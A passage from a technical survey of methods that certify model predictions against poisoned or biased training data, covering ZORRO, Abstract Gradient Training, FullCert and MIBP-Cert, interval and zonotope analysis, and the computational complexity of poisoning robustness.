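Linear regression can also classify, by fitting labels of 0 and 1 and rounding the result. With 1 percent of the labels wrong, 84.4 percent of predictions were robust for handwritten ones and sevens, 72.8 percent for COMPAS and 50.7 percent for a data set on income. Because the method is complete, the other 49.3 percent of the income predictions can flip. For decision trees on COMPAS, Antidote-P could prove only 3 percent of predictions robust at the same error rate. That figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that the trees are less robust than the linear models.

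*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* also computes parameter bounds, a box around all the possible weights. Reusing this box cut the time for 10,000 predictions from 442.5 to 22.0 seconds. But the box treats the weights as independent, when the same labels determine all of them. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* reports a case with 2 percent wrong labels in which 80 percent of the predictions were robust, but the box could not prove that any of them were. With 1 percent wrong labels, it proved 90 percent of the digit predictions robust.

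The choice of perturbed set also affects which predictions are robust. For example, one can model a gender pay gap by assuming that women's salaries in the data are up to $10,000 too low, or that men's are up to $10,000 too high, and different predictions can be robust under each assumption. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* also tested income predictions with up to 12 percent of the labels wrong. No predictions were robust if any label could be wrong. If only negative labels of Black people could be wrong, over 95 percent were robust, but mainly because fewer than 2 percent of the records belonged to Black people.

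### Uncertain features and training that converges

If the features are uncertain as well, the closed formula is no longer practical, so Zhu and colleagues use gradient descent. For each possible training set, gradient descent converges to the same best weights wherever it starts, so their system, ZORRO, can look for a fixed point instead of analysing every step. A fixed point is a description of the weights that represents the same set of weights after another training step. A run that starts inside that set stays inside it, so the best weights it converges to must be there too.

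The one-weight learner from the earlier section, with the update w ← −0.5·w + 1.5·y and a label between 1 and 3, shows how this works. Left to run, it ends at w = y. As a zonotope, the label is again y = 2 + e. If the weight is also 2 + e, a step gives

−0.5·(2 + e) + 1.5·(2 + e) = 2 + e,

so this is a fixed point, and it gives the exact range [1, 3]. Intervals have a fixed point as well, but it is [−1, 5], three times as wide.

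With uncertain features, the zonotope needs simplifying after each step. Zhu and colleagues show a case where repeating these steps made the zonotope grow without limit, even though a fixed point existed. They therefore solve for the fixed point directly by splitting the weights into a plain number, a part that shares its noise terms with the data, and a remainder.

Suppose a learner fits y = w·x to a single example with label 2 and a feature x = 1 + 0.1·e, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Training stops where x²·w = x·y, or

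(1 + 0.2·e + 0.01·e²)·w = 2 + 0.2·e.

1. Without the noise, w = 2.
2. Let d·e be the part of w that is proportional to e. Comparing the terms in e on both sides gives d + 0.2·2 = 0.2, so d = −0.2.
3. The remaining products of noise terms add up to at most 0.022. The remainder r also feeds back into the equation, multiplied by at most 0.21. Solving r = 0.022 + 0.21·r gives r ≈ 0.028.

The weight is therefore 2 − 0.2·e, plus or minus 0.028, so it lies in [1.77, 2.23]. The exact range of 2/x is [1.82, 2.22]. ZORRO does this for many weights at once in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It changes the coordinates so that a box fits the remainder well, encloses the remainder in that box, and finds the side lengths by solving one equation per weight.

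In tests with uncertain labels on car and insurance data, ZORRO proved many more predictions robust than a method that bounds each weight by an interval. At the higher levels of uncertainty, it still proved all of them robust, while the interval method proved few. The exact formula for a single prediction would also avoid the interval method's weakness, so ZORRO's main advance is in handling uncertain features. It proved fewer predictions robust with uncertain features than with uncertain labels, because uncertain features create more products of noise terms. Zhu and colleagues also compared ZORRO's bounds on the model's error with the results of training on every possible world, and found that the bounds were tight for small uncertainties but loosened as the uncertainty grew. They expect other kinds of model to be difficult to handle, since each would need its own zonotope techniques.

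The methods in this section compare as follows.

| Work | Allowed change | Description of the set | Learner | What the method proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Missing, mislabelled or fake records, up to a limit | T and a bias model | Decision tree | One label is robust; may fail to find a proof |
| Li and colleagues | Up to n examples removed | Label counts near x, then individual removals | Nearest neighbours, including the choice of K | One label is robust or not, given enough time |
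| Karlaš and colleagues | Gaps with a finite list of candidates | A list of candidates for each record | Nearest neighbours with fixed K | One label is certain or not |
| *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* | Up to k wrong labels | An interval for each label and the limit k | Least squares | The exact range of one prediction |
| Zhu and colleagues | Uncertain features and labels, with no limit on how many are wrong | A zonotope | Ridge regression | A range that covers every possible model |

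## Can the training of a neural network be abstracted?

The learners in the last two sections count labels, compare distances or solve a single equation. Neural network training repeats a small update many times, and each update depends on all the weights from the previous one. One can still run this process on intervals instead of numbers, and the result is sound for any number of steps. But the intervals widen as training goes on, often much faster than the true range of the weights.

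### From training sets to a box of weights

Parameter bounds form a box containing all the weights that training on a set in Δ(T) can produce. If every choice of weights in the box gives x the same label, no allowed training set can change that label.

To check this, one computes an interval for each class score. Suppose "harmless" scores in [2.1, 3.0] and "malware" in [0.4, 1.9]. The lowest score for "harmless" is above the highest for "malware", so the prediction is robust. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable, and certified correct if it also matches the true label. The same box can give an upper limit on the average loss over a test set, which matters when an attacker wants to ruin the whole model rather than change one label.

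The box is built by induction over the training steps. Before training, the weights have known starting values, so the box is a single point. If the box contains every possible list of weights before a step, and the abstract version of the step is sound, the new box contains every possible list after it. The box for a network with 1,000 weights needs 2,000 limits, however many training sets Δ(T) contains.

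### One training step on intervals

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and one output p:

z = u·x, h = ReLU(z), p = v·h.

The learner adjusts the weights u and v to reduce the squared loss (p − 2)², where 2 is the label. Suppose earlier steps have left u in [1, 1.1] and v in [0.5, 0.6], and an attacker may have set x to any value in [1, 1.2]. The learning rate λ, which controls the size of each step, is 0.1. The network is made up for illustration, but the analysis uses the same interval operations as the published methods.

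| Stage | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | z = u·x | [1, 1.32] |
| | h = ReLU(z) | [1, 1.32] |
| | p = v·h | [0.5, 0.792] |
| Loss | g = 2·(p − 2) | [−3, −2.416] |
| Gradients | for v: h·g | [−3.96, −2.416] |
| | for u: x·v·g | [−2.16, −1.208] |
| Update | v − 0.1·(gradient for v) | [0.742, 0.996] |
| | u − 0.1·(gradient for u) | [1.121, 1.316] |

Here g is the derivative of the loss with respect to p. The derivative of ReLU is 1 because z is always positive. Both gradients are negative, so both weights increase.

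Each weight's interval was 0.1 wide before the step. Afterwards, the intervals for u and v are 0.195 and 0.254 wide. The exact ranges, [1.150, 1.274] for u and [0.800, 0.919] for v, are only 0.124 and 0.119 wide. To reach its interval's lower limit of 0.742, v would have to be 0.6 in the forward pass and 0.5 in the update of the same step.

Real networks have many neurons per layer, so the products become matrix multiplications. Sosnin and colleagues report that an interval matrix multiplication takes at most about four times as much work as an ordinary one. They also extended CROWN's linear bounds to uncertain weights for the forward pass. CROWN uses either a neuron's upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is itself an interval that contains zero, neither bound is safe, so the method uses the neuron's plain interval instead. With uncertain weights,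 CROWN is also no longer always tighter than interval analysis, because the width of a product of several interval matrices depends on the order of multiplication, and CROWN starts from the output while interval analysis starts from the input. CROWN tends to do better on deep networks, and intervals can do better on shallow, wide ones, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both and keep the tighter limits. For the backward pass they use only intervals, because linear bounds on the loss gradient were loose.

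### Limiting how many examples may change

The method in Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 paper, Abstract Gradient Training, can limit the attacker to n examples. For each example in a batch, it computes two intervals for the gradient of each weight. One assumes that the example itself is unaltered and allows only for the uncertain weights. The other also allows for an alteration of the example. Suppose a batch of four has these upper limits for the gradient of one weight:

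| Example | Unaltered | Possibly altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For a batch of b examples, the upper limit of the average gradient is

(sum of the unaltered limits + sum of the n largest differences) / b.

With n = 2, the upper limit is (4 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2.5. If all four examples could change, it would be 3. The method computes the lower limit in the same way from the gradients' lower limits. It then subtracts λ times the upper gradient limit from the weight's lower limit, and λ times the lower gradient limit from the weight's upper limit.

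It repeats this selection separately for every weight, so it also covers combinations that cannot occur, as in the earlier example with three gradients.

Bounding the effect of removing two examples requires only the unaltered column. The average gradient is highest when the two lowest gradients are removed, which gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Inserted examples are harder to bound because their features could be anything and their gradients arbitrarily large. Sosnin and colleagues solve this by clipping, which replaces any gradient above a limit κ with κ and any below −κ with −κ. If κ = 5 and an attacker replaces two of the four examples, the upper bound on the average is (2 + 1 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.25. The guarantee holds only if the learner also clips gradients during ordinary training, so here the method does require changing the learner.

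Because the budget n applies to each batch, the analysis covers far more alterations than the guarantee does. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues train a network to predict household electricity use from about two million records, in batches of 10,000. With n = 100, the analysis allows for about 20,500 alterations over the 205 batches, but the guarantee for the whole data set covers only 100. They suggest a less pessimistic reading for attackers who don't control the order of the data. If the poisoned records end up in random batches, one can bound the probability that any batch contains more than n of them. The guarantee then holds only with high probability.

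Large batches help because the same n examples make up a smaller share of each average. In the electricity tests, the bounds tightened as the batches grew and loosened with wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates.

The width of the bounds also depends on whether labels or features change. On a small classification problem, flipping five labels gave bounds about as wide as slightly altering the features of 200 examples, because a flip moves a label all the way from 0 to 1. In regression, where both changes can be equally small, altered features widen the bounds more because they affect both the forward and backward passes, while labels affect only the backward pass.

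### Why the bounds grow

A learner with a single weight θ shows how quickly intervals can widen. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. At each step, the weight moves a fraction λ of the way towards a data value x:

θ ← θ − λ(θ − x).

The weight θ starts from a known value, and x is uncertain by ±ε. Whatever x is, θ approaches it, so the width of θ's true range approaches 2ε.

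In interval arithmetic, the width of θ − x is the width of θ plus 2ε. Subtracting λ times this from θ adds the widths again, so each step turns a width W into

(1 + λ)·W + 2λε.

Starting from zero, the width after t steps is 2ε((1 + λ)^t − 1). With λ = 0.1, the widths grow as follows.

| Steps | True width, as a multiple of 2ε | Interval width, as a multiple of 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
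| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 5.73 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116.39 |

After 50 steps, the interval is about 116 times as wide as the range that θ settles into. It is too wide because θ appears twice in the update. If we write the update as (1 − λ)θ + λx, where θ appears only once, interval arithmetic gives the true width at every step. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the weights through several layers, and no such simple rewriting is available.

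In their analysis of FullCert, Lorenz and colleagues point out that subtracting two intervals adds their widths, so a weight's interval can never shrink, even when training brings all the weight's possible values closer together. They conclude that fewer training steps give more precise results.

The one-weight learner supports this. With λ = 0.1, it takes 44 steps to cover 99 percent of the distance to x, and the interval is then 65 times 2ε. With λ = 0.5, it takes seven steps, and the interval is 16 times 2ε. In FullCert's tests, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased certified accuracy from 71 to 75 percent, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to faster convergence. At a rate of 10, certified accuracy fell to 72 percent.

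### When training converges but the analysis does not

FullCert's convergence analysis covers a simplified case in which the loss has a single lowest point and every step uses the whole training set. Let θ* be the best weight. Ordinary gradient descent changes the squared distance (θ − θ*)² in one step by

−2λ(θ − θ*)·G + λ²G²,

where G is the gradient at θ. A suitably decreasing learning rate keeps the second term under control. The first term is negative, because the gradient is positive when θ is above θ* and negative when it is below. The weight therefore moves closer to its target.

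With uncertain training data, θ and θ* are both intervals. While they don't overlap, the sign of θ − θ* is known and the argument still works. Once they overlap, θ − θ* can have either sign, and interval arithmetic can no longer rule out that the step moves the weight away from its target. The analysis may therefore start to diverge just as the real training runs reach their best weights. Lorenz and colleagues point out that the approximation causes this divergence. An exact analysis would converge whenever ordinary training converges on every allowed training set.

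Another possible remedy, by the same argument, is to start training close to the target. Lorenz and colleagues first trained networks to various levels of accuracy on 100 clean examples, and then ran FullCert from there. Networks that started out more accurate ended with higher certified accuracy. Without this preparation, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75 percent on Two-Moons, an artificial data set of points in two interleaving half circles, and 60 percent on images of handwritten ones and sevens. Each coordinate of a point could change by up to 0.001, and each pixel by up to 0.0001.

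These percentages refer to a stronger property than training-time robustness alone. FullCert proves

L(T′)(x′) = y for every T′ in Δ(T) and every x′ in N(x),

where y is the true label of x. It therefore covers an attacker who alters the training data and the input. Once the box of weights is available, this takes little extra work, since the final forward pass can use a box of inputs as easily as a single one. FullCert was the first method to give such joint guarantees without a probability of error. They hold for exact arithmetic, though, because the software it builds on doesn't round interval limits outwards. Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in practice.

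FullCert allows every training example to change, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the share of examples that may be altered. This explains why, unlike in Abstract Gradient Training, batch size made almost no difference to FullCert's results, which were 72.5 percent for batches of 50 and 70.5 percent for batches of 1,000.

### Encoding each step exactly

Much of the widening occurs within a single step, where the same weight appears in the forward pass, the gradient and the update. Lorenz and colleagues designed MIBP-Cert to preserve the links between these appearances. It writes the whole step as one mixed-integer bilinear program (MIBP), an optimisation problem whose variables are the training inputs, the old weights, the neurons' values, the gradients and the new weights. Equations and inequalities connect these variables. Some are bilinear, meaning that they multiply two variables, such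 as an uncertain weight and an uncertain input. Others use integer variables to record the sign of a ReLU's input.

A solver then finds the lowest and highest values that each new weight can take under all the constraints. For a network with m weights, this means solving 2m such problems per step. For the above network with one hidden neuron, this kind of encoding gives the exact ranges, [1.150, 1.274] and [0.800, 0.919]. For the learner that moves towards x, it turns a width W into (1 − λ)·W + 2λε, so the width approaches 2ε instead of growing without limit. The bounds can also shrink during training, which is impossible in FullCert.

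The encoding isn't always exact. Curved functions have to be approximated, so Lorenz and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·p) for labels y of −1 and 1, which is piecewise linear. The data can also still take different values in different steps, as in the earlier example of the overshooting learner.

On Two-Moons, the three methods achieved the following certified accuracy when every coordinate of every training point could move by up to ε.

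| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

For small changes, the two methods perform similarly because the intervals have little width to amplify. But at ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert is about ten points ahead.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The FullCert figures come from its own paper, which used 1,000 training points by default, while MIBP-Cert trained on 100. For Abstract Gradient Training, Lorenz and colleagues trained new networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer and set n to the size of the training set. This makes the attackers equally strong but leaves Abstract Gradient Training's budget unused. Lorenz and colleagues also conclude from the spread between runs that MIBP-Cert is much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at ε =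 0.01 against 11.2 for FullCert. But with 200 test points, each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so 0.06 is probably a fraction, meaning six percentage points. MIBP-Cert would then still be more stable than FullCert, but by much less.

On other small data sets, MIBP-Cert matched or beat FullCert throughout. On a data set of breast tumours described by 30 features, MIBP-Cert's certified accuracy was 94 percent against FullCert's 83 percent at ε = 0.001, and 51 percent against 38 percent at ε = 0.01.

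### Missing answers in a health survey

MIBP-Cert's constraints can also express changes that don't fit into a box. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network to predict how often people visit a doctor, using a survey of 714 adults over 50 with 14 questions on topics such as health, sleep and employment. Some people had not answered the question on mental health, and those in poor mental health may have been more likely to skip it. For each missing answer, Δ(T) therefore contains every valid answer. An answer consists of one 0-or-1 variable per option, and a constraint makes these variables add up to 1.

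| Assumption about the training data | Predictions proved robust | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers are accurate | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental health answers could be anything | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Any missing answer could be anything | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| People may have rated their mental health one level too high | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The test set was a tenth of the survey, or about 71 people, so 98.6 percent is all but one of them. The missing answers therefore have little effect on the network's predictions, but only 56.3 percent of those predictions were right even on the original data.

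MIBP-Cert's main limitation is its running time. On Two-Moons with ε = 0.0001, one pass through the training data for a tiny network took MIBP-Cert 19 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert and 0.04 for Abstract Gradient Training. In a separate test at ε = 0.01, the first pass took 4.8 seconds for a network with 102 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. Larger changes to the data also make the search harder, because more neurons can have either sign. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

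### Encoding the whole training run

In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision MIBP-Cert loses by splitting training into single steps. They extended Abstract Gradient Training to optimisation problems that cover several steps, or all of them. They then trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points from a Two-Moons data set, where one label might be wrong. The table gives the total width of the ten weight intervals.

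| Analysis | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact encoding, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact encoding, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact encoding, all 14 steps at once | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Encoding single steps exactly narrowed the intervals by less than half, leaving them 13 times as wide as the bounds from the full encoding. In this example, most of the remaining error came from discarding information between steps about which label was wrong. The full encoding was also faster than the five-step version. It requires solving one large problem for each bound, whereas the shorter windows require new bounds on all the weights after each window.

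With only 128 possible flips, Sosnin and colleagues could retrain on every variant and check the method against the results. Each of the ten limits from the full encoding was exact, meaning that some flip produced it. The method still could not prove robustness for a few inputs whose label no flip could change, because the box also contains combinations of weights that no single flip produces. A polytope, which can record relations between weights, would exclude some of these combinations.

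They also tried dropping the whole-number requirement and replacing each product with linear bounds, which turns the full encoding into a linear program. This took 157 seconds but gave a width of 207.7, worse than the width from exactly encoding one step at a time.

### Larger networks

For networks of more practical size, Sosnin and colleagues use intervals and CROWN's linear bounds. To reduce the training they must analyse, they start from a network that has already learned most of the task from trusted data and fine-tune only its last layers on data that may be poisoned.

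In the 2024 paper, the researchers tested this on retinal scans. They used a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons to tell healthy eyes from diseased ones. They first trained it on scans of healthy eyes and of eyes with two kinds of disease, using a method that made it less sensitive to small changes in the images. They then fine-tuned the dense layer on scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), and assumed that an attacker could alter these scans. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, 3,000 of them with drusen.

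As the attacker's budget grows, the guaranteed accuracy falls and eventually drops below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. Up to that point, fine-tuning cannot lower the network's overall accuracy, whatever the attacker does within the budget. When the attacker could change only labels, that point came at about 600 scans per batch, or 20 percent of the drusen scans. (An appendix gives the share of new scans in each batch as 30 percent, in which case 600 would be a third of them.) When the attacker could change only images, it came at about 500 scans, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.02. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could replace images and labels freely, and in that case clipping allowed a trade-off between guaranteed accuracy and accuracy on clean data.

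Joint guarantees against poisoning and altered test images were much harder to obtain. Even with no poisoning, a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test image pushed the guaranteed accuracy below 50 percent. This is partly due to the simple bounds used at test time, and Sosnin and colleagues note that a more precise verifier could give better results.

The researchers also ran attacks to see how loose the bounds are. Randomly mislabelling drusen scans as healthy reduced accuracy considerably, but accuracy stayed above the guaranteed minimum. In the electricity task, attacks designed to push particular weights as far as possible left them close to their normal course, while the bounds were much wider. These attacks were simple, so the true worst case lies between their results and the bounds.

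The extra time was usually modest, as the seconds per training step show.

| Task | Abstract Gradient Training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering a car | 53 | 42 |

Sosnin and colleagues say the analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but for the retinal scans it took almost ten times as long. Even then it is fast enough to run alongside training, and the difficulty is keeping the bounds tight. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and none of the four tasks used more than three passes. Guarantees are also weaker with more than two classes, because intervals give loose bounds on the loss function usually used there. On all ten digits with flipped labels, ensembles trained on separate parts of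 the data gave stronger guarantees than this analysis in every case tested.

### Deleted records and private predictions

A box of weights that covers removals is also useful when people ask a company to delete their data. The company would normally have to retrain the model, or part of it, without their records. The 2025 version of Abstract Gradient Training describes a way to postpone this retraining. The company trains once with a removal budget of n and keeps the box. For each later query, it checks whether the prediction is the same for all the weights in the box. If so, retraining without the deleted records would not change the prediction, as long as there are at most n of them and retraining would use the same starting weights, data order and settings. The guarantee applies only to the model's predictions, because the original weights still depend on the deleted records.

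Replacement guarantees can help with differential privacy. A company can protect its training data by adding random noise to each prediction before releasing it. The amount of noise depends on how much the prediction could change if one person's record were replaced. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the largest change over all training sets is 1, and noise on that scale can obscure the answer. Many predictions are much more stable than this worst case.

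Suppose Abstract Gradient Training proves that a prediction would survive n′ replacements. Sosnin and colleagues show that a measure called smooth sensitivity, which takes account of the actual training set, is then at most

e^(−β·n′),

where β can be up to a sixth of the privacy parameter ε. (This ε is unrelated to the limit on feature changes, and smaller values mean stricter privacy.) With ε = 2 and n′ = 15, β is 1/3 and the bound is e^(−5), or about 0.007 instead of 1. The scale of the noise shrinks in proportion to this bound.

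The method was tested on artificial clusters of points, retinal scans and film reviews. Predictions stayed almost as accurate as without noise at values of ε up to ten times smaller than worst-case noise would have required for the same accuracy. The gain was largest when the classes were well separated or the training set was large. Close to the boundary between two classes, replacing a single record may change the label, so the method can't improve on the worst case there.

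## Is the training-time problem computationally harder?

Training-time robustness can be computationally harder or easier to decide than test-time robustness, depending on the learner and the allowed change. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how computing time must grow with the size of a problem. Training takes many more steps than a single prediction, and sets of training sets are awkward to describe, but neither fact establishes how much time the best possible algorithm would need.

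A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a y such that, for every z, some condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm and that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder still. These classes describe worst cases, so a verifier may still handle many practical instances quickly.

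### Neural networks with changed inputs

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves the same for deciding whether an adversarial input exists, meaning whether some allowed change to x alters the prediction.

The proof uses a network that evaluates a logical formula. For a formula with n true-or-false variables, the allowed inputs fill the box [0, 1]^n around the centre (½, …, ½). A coordinate above ½ stands for "true" and any other for "false". The network predicts class 0 at the centre. Everywhere else in the box, it predicts class 1 exactly when the corresponding truth values satisfy the formula. An adversarial input therefore exists exactly when some truth values satisfy the formula, and deciding whether such values exist is a standard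 NP-complete problem. Deciding whether the network is robust is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the original proof in *Reluplex*. For example, the original proof used the altered input as the certificate for a "yes" answer, but that input can contain real numbers with infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU's input is positive, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, trying every combination of signs solves the whole problem in polynomial time.

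Other simplifications help less. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) with one layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the problem is still hard when the weights are small and sparse, even with one hidden layer. Without ReLUs, however, a network is a weighted sum plus a constant, and Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the usual verification questions can then be answered in polynomial time.

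### Linear classifiers with changed labels

A linear classifier predicts one of two labels, +1 or −1, according to the sign of w·x + b. For a fixed classifier, the straight-line distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4, so no change to x shorter than 4 can alter the prediction. Calculating this distance takes little more computation than making the prediction.

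Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who flips training labels so that the trained classifier gives x a chosen label. The attacker knows the victim will train a linear classifier, but not which learner the victim will use. Gupta and colleagues therefore define robustness, r, as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives x the chosen label. They prove that deciding whether r is below a threshold κ is NP-complete.

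The proof starts from the vertex cover problem. Given a set of points, called vertices, and links between them, called edges, one must choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has a chosen vertex at one end or both. The training set has one feature for each vertex and one extra feature:

| Example | Features equal to 1 (all others are 0) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One for each vertex | The vertex's own feature | −1 |
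| One for each edge | The features of its two vertices and the extra feature | +1 |
| The input x | The extra feature | The attacker wants −1 |

Suppose b = 0 and the attacker flips neither vertex of some edge. Then both vertices' weights must be negative, and the extra weight must be negative because x has to get the label −1. The edge's score is the sum of these three weights, so it is negative, which contradicts the edge's label of +1. The attacker must therefore flip a vertex of that edge or the edge itself, and flipping a vertex works at least as well. Conversely, flipping the vertices of any cover is enough, because a classifier with weight 3 for those vertices and −1 for everything else fits all the labels and gives x the label −1. The smallest number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle.

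The published proof does not account for the constant b. A classifier with every weight equal to 1 and b = −1.5 fits all the original labels and gives x the label −1 without any flips. The theorem still holds, because adding κ examples with all features 0 and label +1 fixes the proof. Fewer than κ flips leave at least one of these examples unchanged, so b must be at least 0.

Since exact answers take too long on large data sets, Gupta and colleagues compute bounds on r. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into parts, find the exact minimum for each part with mixed-integer programming, and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of x with the chosen label, train a classifier, and count the original training examples it gets wrong. They tested both on 15 data sets, including these four:

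| Data set | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.2 | 3,548.2 | 93% |
| Emo (texts, BERT features) | 11,678 | 560.5 | 2,153.3 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542.1 | 33% |

Across all 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 to 32 percent of the training set. In one case, two flips were enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the data sets. Small parts of the training set often contribute nothing to the lower bound, since a linear classifier with hundreds of features can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples. Even so, the lower bound exceeded 500 flips for 5 percent of the test points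 in the census data.

The last column of the table shows how often a classifier retrained on the flipped labels gave x the chosen label. The low rates for digits and census income show that r differs from training-time robustness for a particular learner, which may not find a suitable classifier even when one exists.

A lower bound on r does not guarantee that the prediction is robust if the learner tolerates training errors, because such a learner can change its prediction after fewer than r flips. Suppose the ten files from the first section lie on a line at positions 1 to 10, with the malware at 3, 7 and 9. For a new file at 5.5, r is 4 if the attacker wants the label "malware". The majority learner predicts the most common training label for every file, so three flips are enough to change its prediction. This constant rule is also a linear classifier, with w = 0.

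The contrast with the distance formula depends on this definition of robustness. As explained earlier, finding the worst k flips for a linear classifier trained by least squares only requires sorting the labels by their effect on the prediction, so label flips alone don't make the problem NP-complete.

### What the Σ₂ᵖ theorem covers

In MIBP-Cert, Lorenz and colleagues write that computing tight bounds on the final model under changed training data is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and they cite Marro and Lombardi. The cited theorem concerns a different problem. Its starting point is one input x, a neighbourhood N(x), a network whose weights θ are still open, and a rule that says which weights are valid. The question is whether there are valid weights θ such that

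f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x′ in N(x).

Marro and Lombardi proved that the problem of choosing weights that make a network robust at test time is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their problem involves no training set, learner or poisoning. It restricts which weights are valid, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would make the network robust everywhere. In the proof, each weight must be 0 or 1.

The two-part form, "there are weights such that for every input", puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. An attacker who poisons training data only needs to find a T′ in Δ(T) with L(T′)(x) ≠ L(T)(x), and we can check a proposed T′ by training on it and looking at the prediction for x. Marro and Lombardi's own results support this reasoning, since they show that finding adversarial inputs is in NP for any polynomial-time classifier whose inputs have a fixed number of digits. If training takes polynomial time, "train on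 T′, then classify x" is such a classifier, with the training set as its input.

For learners of this kind, the poisoning question is therefore in NP, like the search for an adversarial input. It can't be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ. Computing tight parameter bounds is not much harder, since one can find a weight's highest possible value by repeatedly asking whether some T′ pushes it above a given number. A second "for every" can return if L is defined as finding the best possible model instead of running a fixed number of steps, because proving a model is the best means comparing it with all others.

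Membership in NP is only an upper limit on the difficulty. It does not establish whether the problem is NP-complete for ordinary gradient descent, and it does not account for the much greater length of a training run. A small budget also limits the worst case. Removing at most two of 13,007 examples gives about 85 million possible training sets, and for any fixed budget this number grows only polynomially with the size of T. Hardness results of this kind therefore let the budget grow with the data.

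Σ₂ᵖ does appear in one problem related to poisoning. Wurm studied backdoor detection in a trained network, which means deciding whether some trigger pattern produces the attacker's chosen class on every input. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel of the trigger must come from a finite list of values. But it concerns one trained model, not a set of training sets.

Wurm also shows that verification can be harder when the weights are uncertain, as they are in the last step of FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training, which checks a prediction against a box of weights. For a fixed input and a ReLU network, Wurm proved that deciding whether the output is positive for all weights in the box is ∀ℝ-complete. This means it is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which researchers believe to be harder than coNP. Narrowing the box doesn't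 make the problem easier. The proof relies on weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutional layers do, and Wurm leaves open the case where every connection has its own interval. Replacing the training sets by a box of weights may therefore make the exact question harder, but both methods avoid this by computing only approximate bounds on the output.

### When changed training data are the easier problem

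Take a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1, which uses only the closest training example. Suppose an attacker may remove up to n examples and no two are equally far from x. Let c be the number of examples that are closer to x than the first one with a different label. To change the prediction, the attacker must remove all c of them, and that is also enough. The prediction therefore survives exactly when

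c > n.

If the four nearest files are harmless and the fifth is malware, removing any three files leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing the nearest four changes it. The test is sound and complete, and it takes one pass to find the nearest example with a different label and another to count the closer ones.

For this classifier, robustness to changed inputs is harder to verify than robustness to removals. Verifying it requires finding how far x can move before an example with another label becomes the nearest. With straight-line distance, the region where a given example is nearest has flat sides, up to one for each other example. One way to get the exact answer is to find the point closest to x in each region that belongs to another label. This still takes polynomial time, but it requires solving many small optimisation problems instead of counting.

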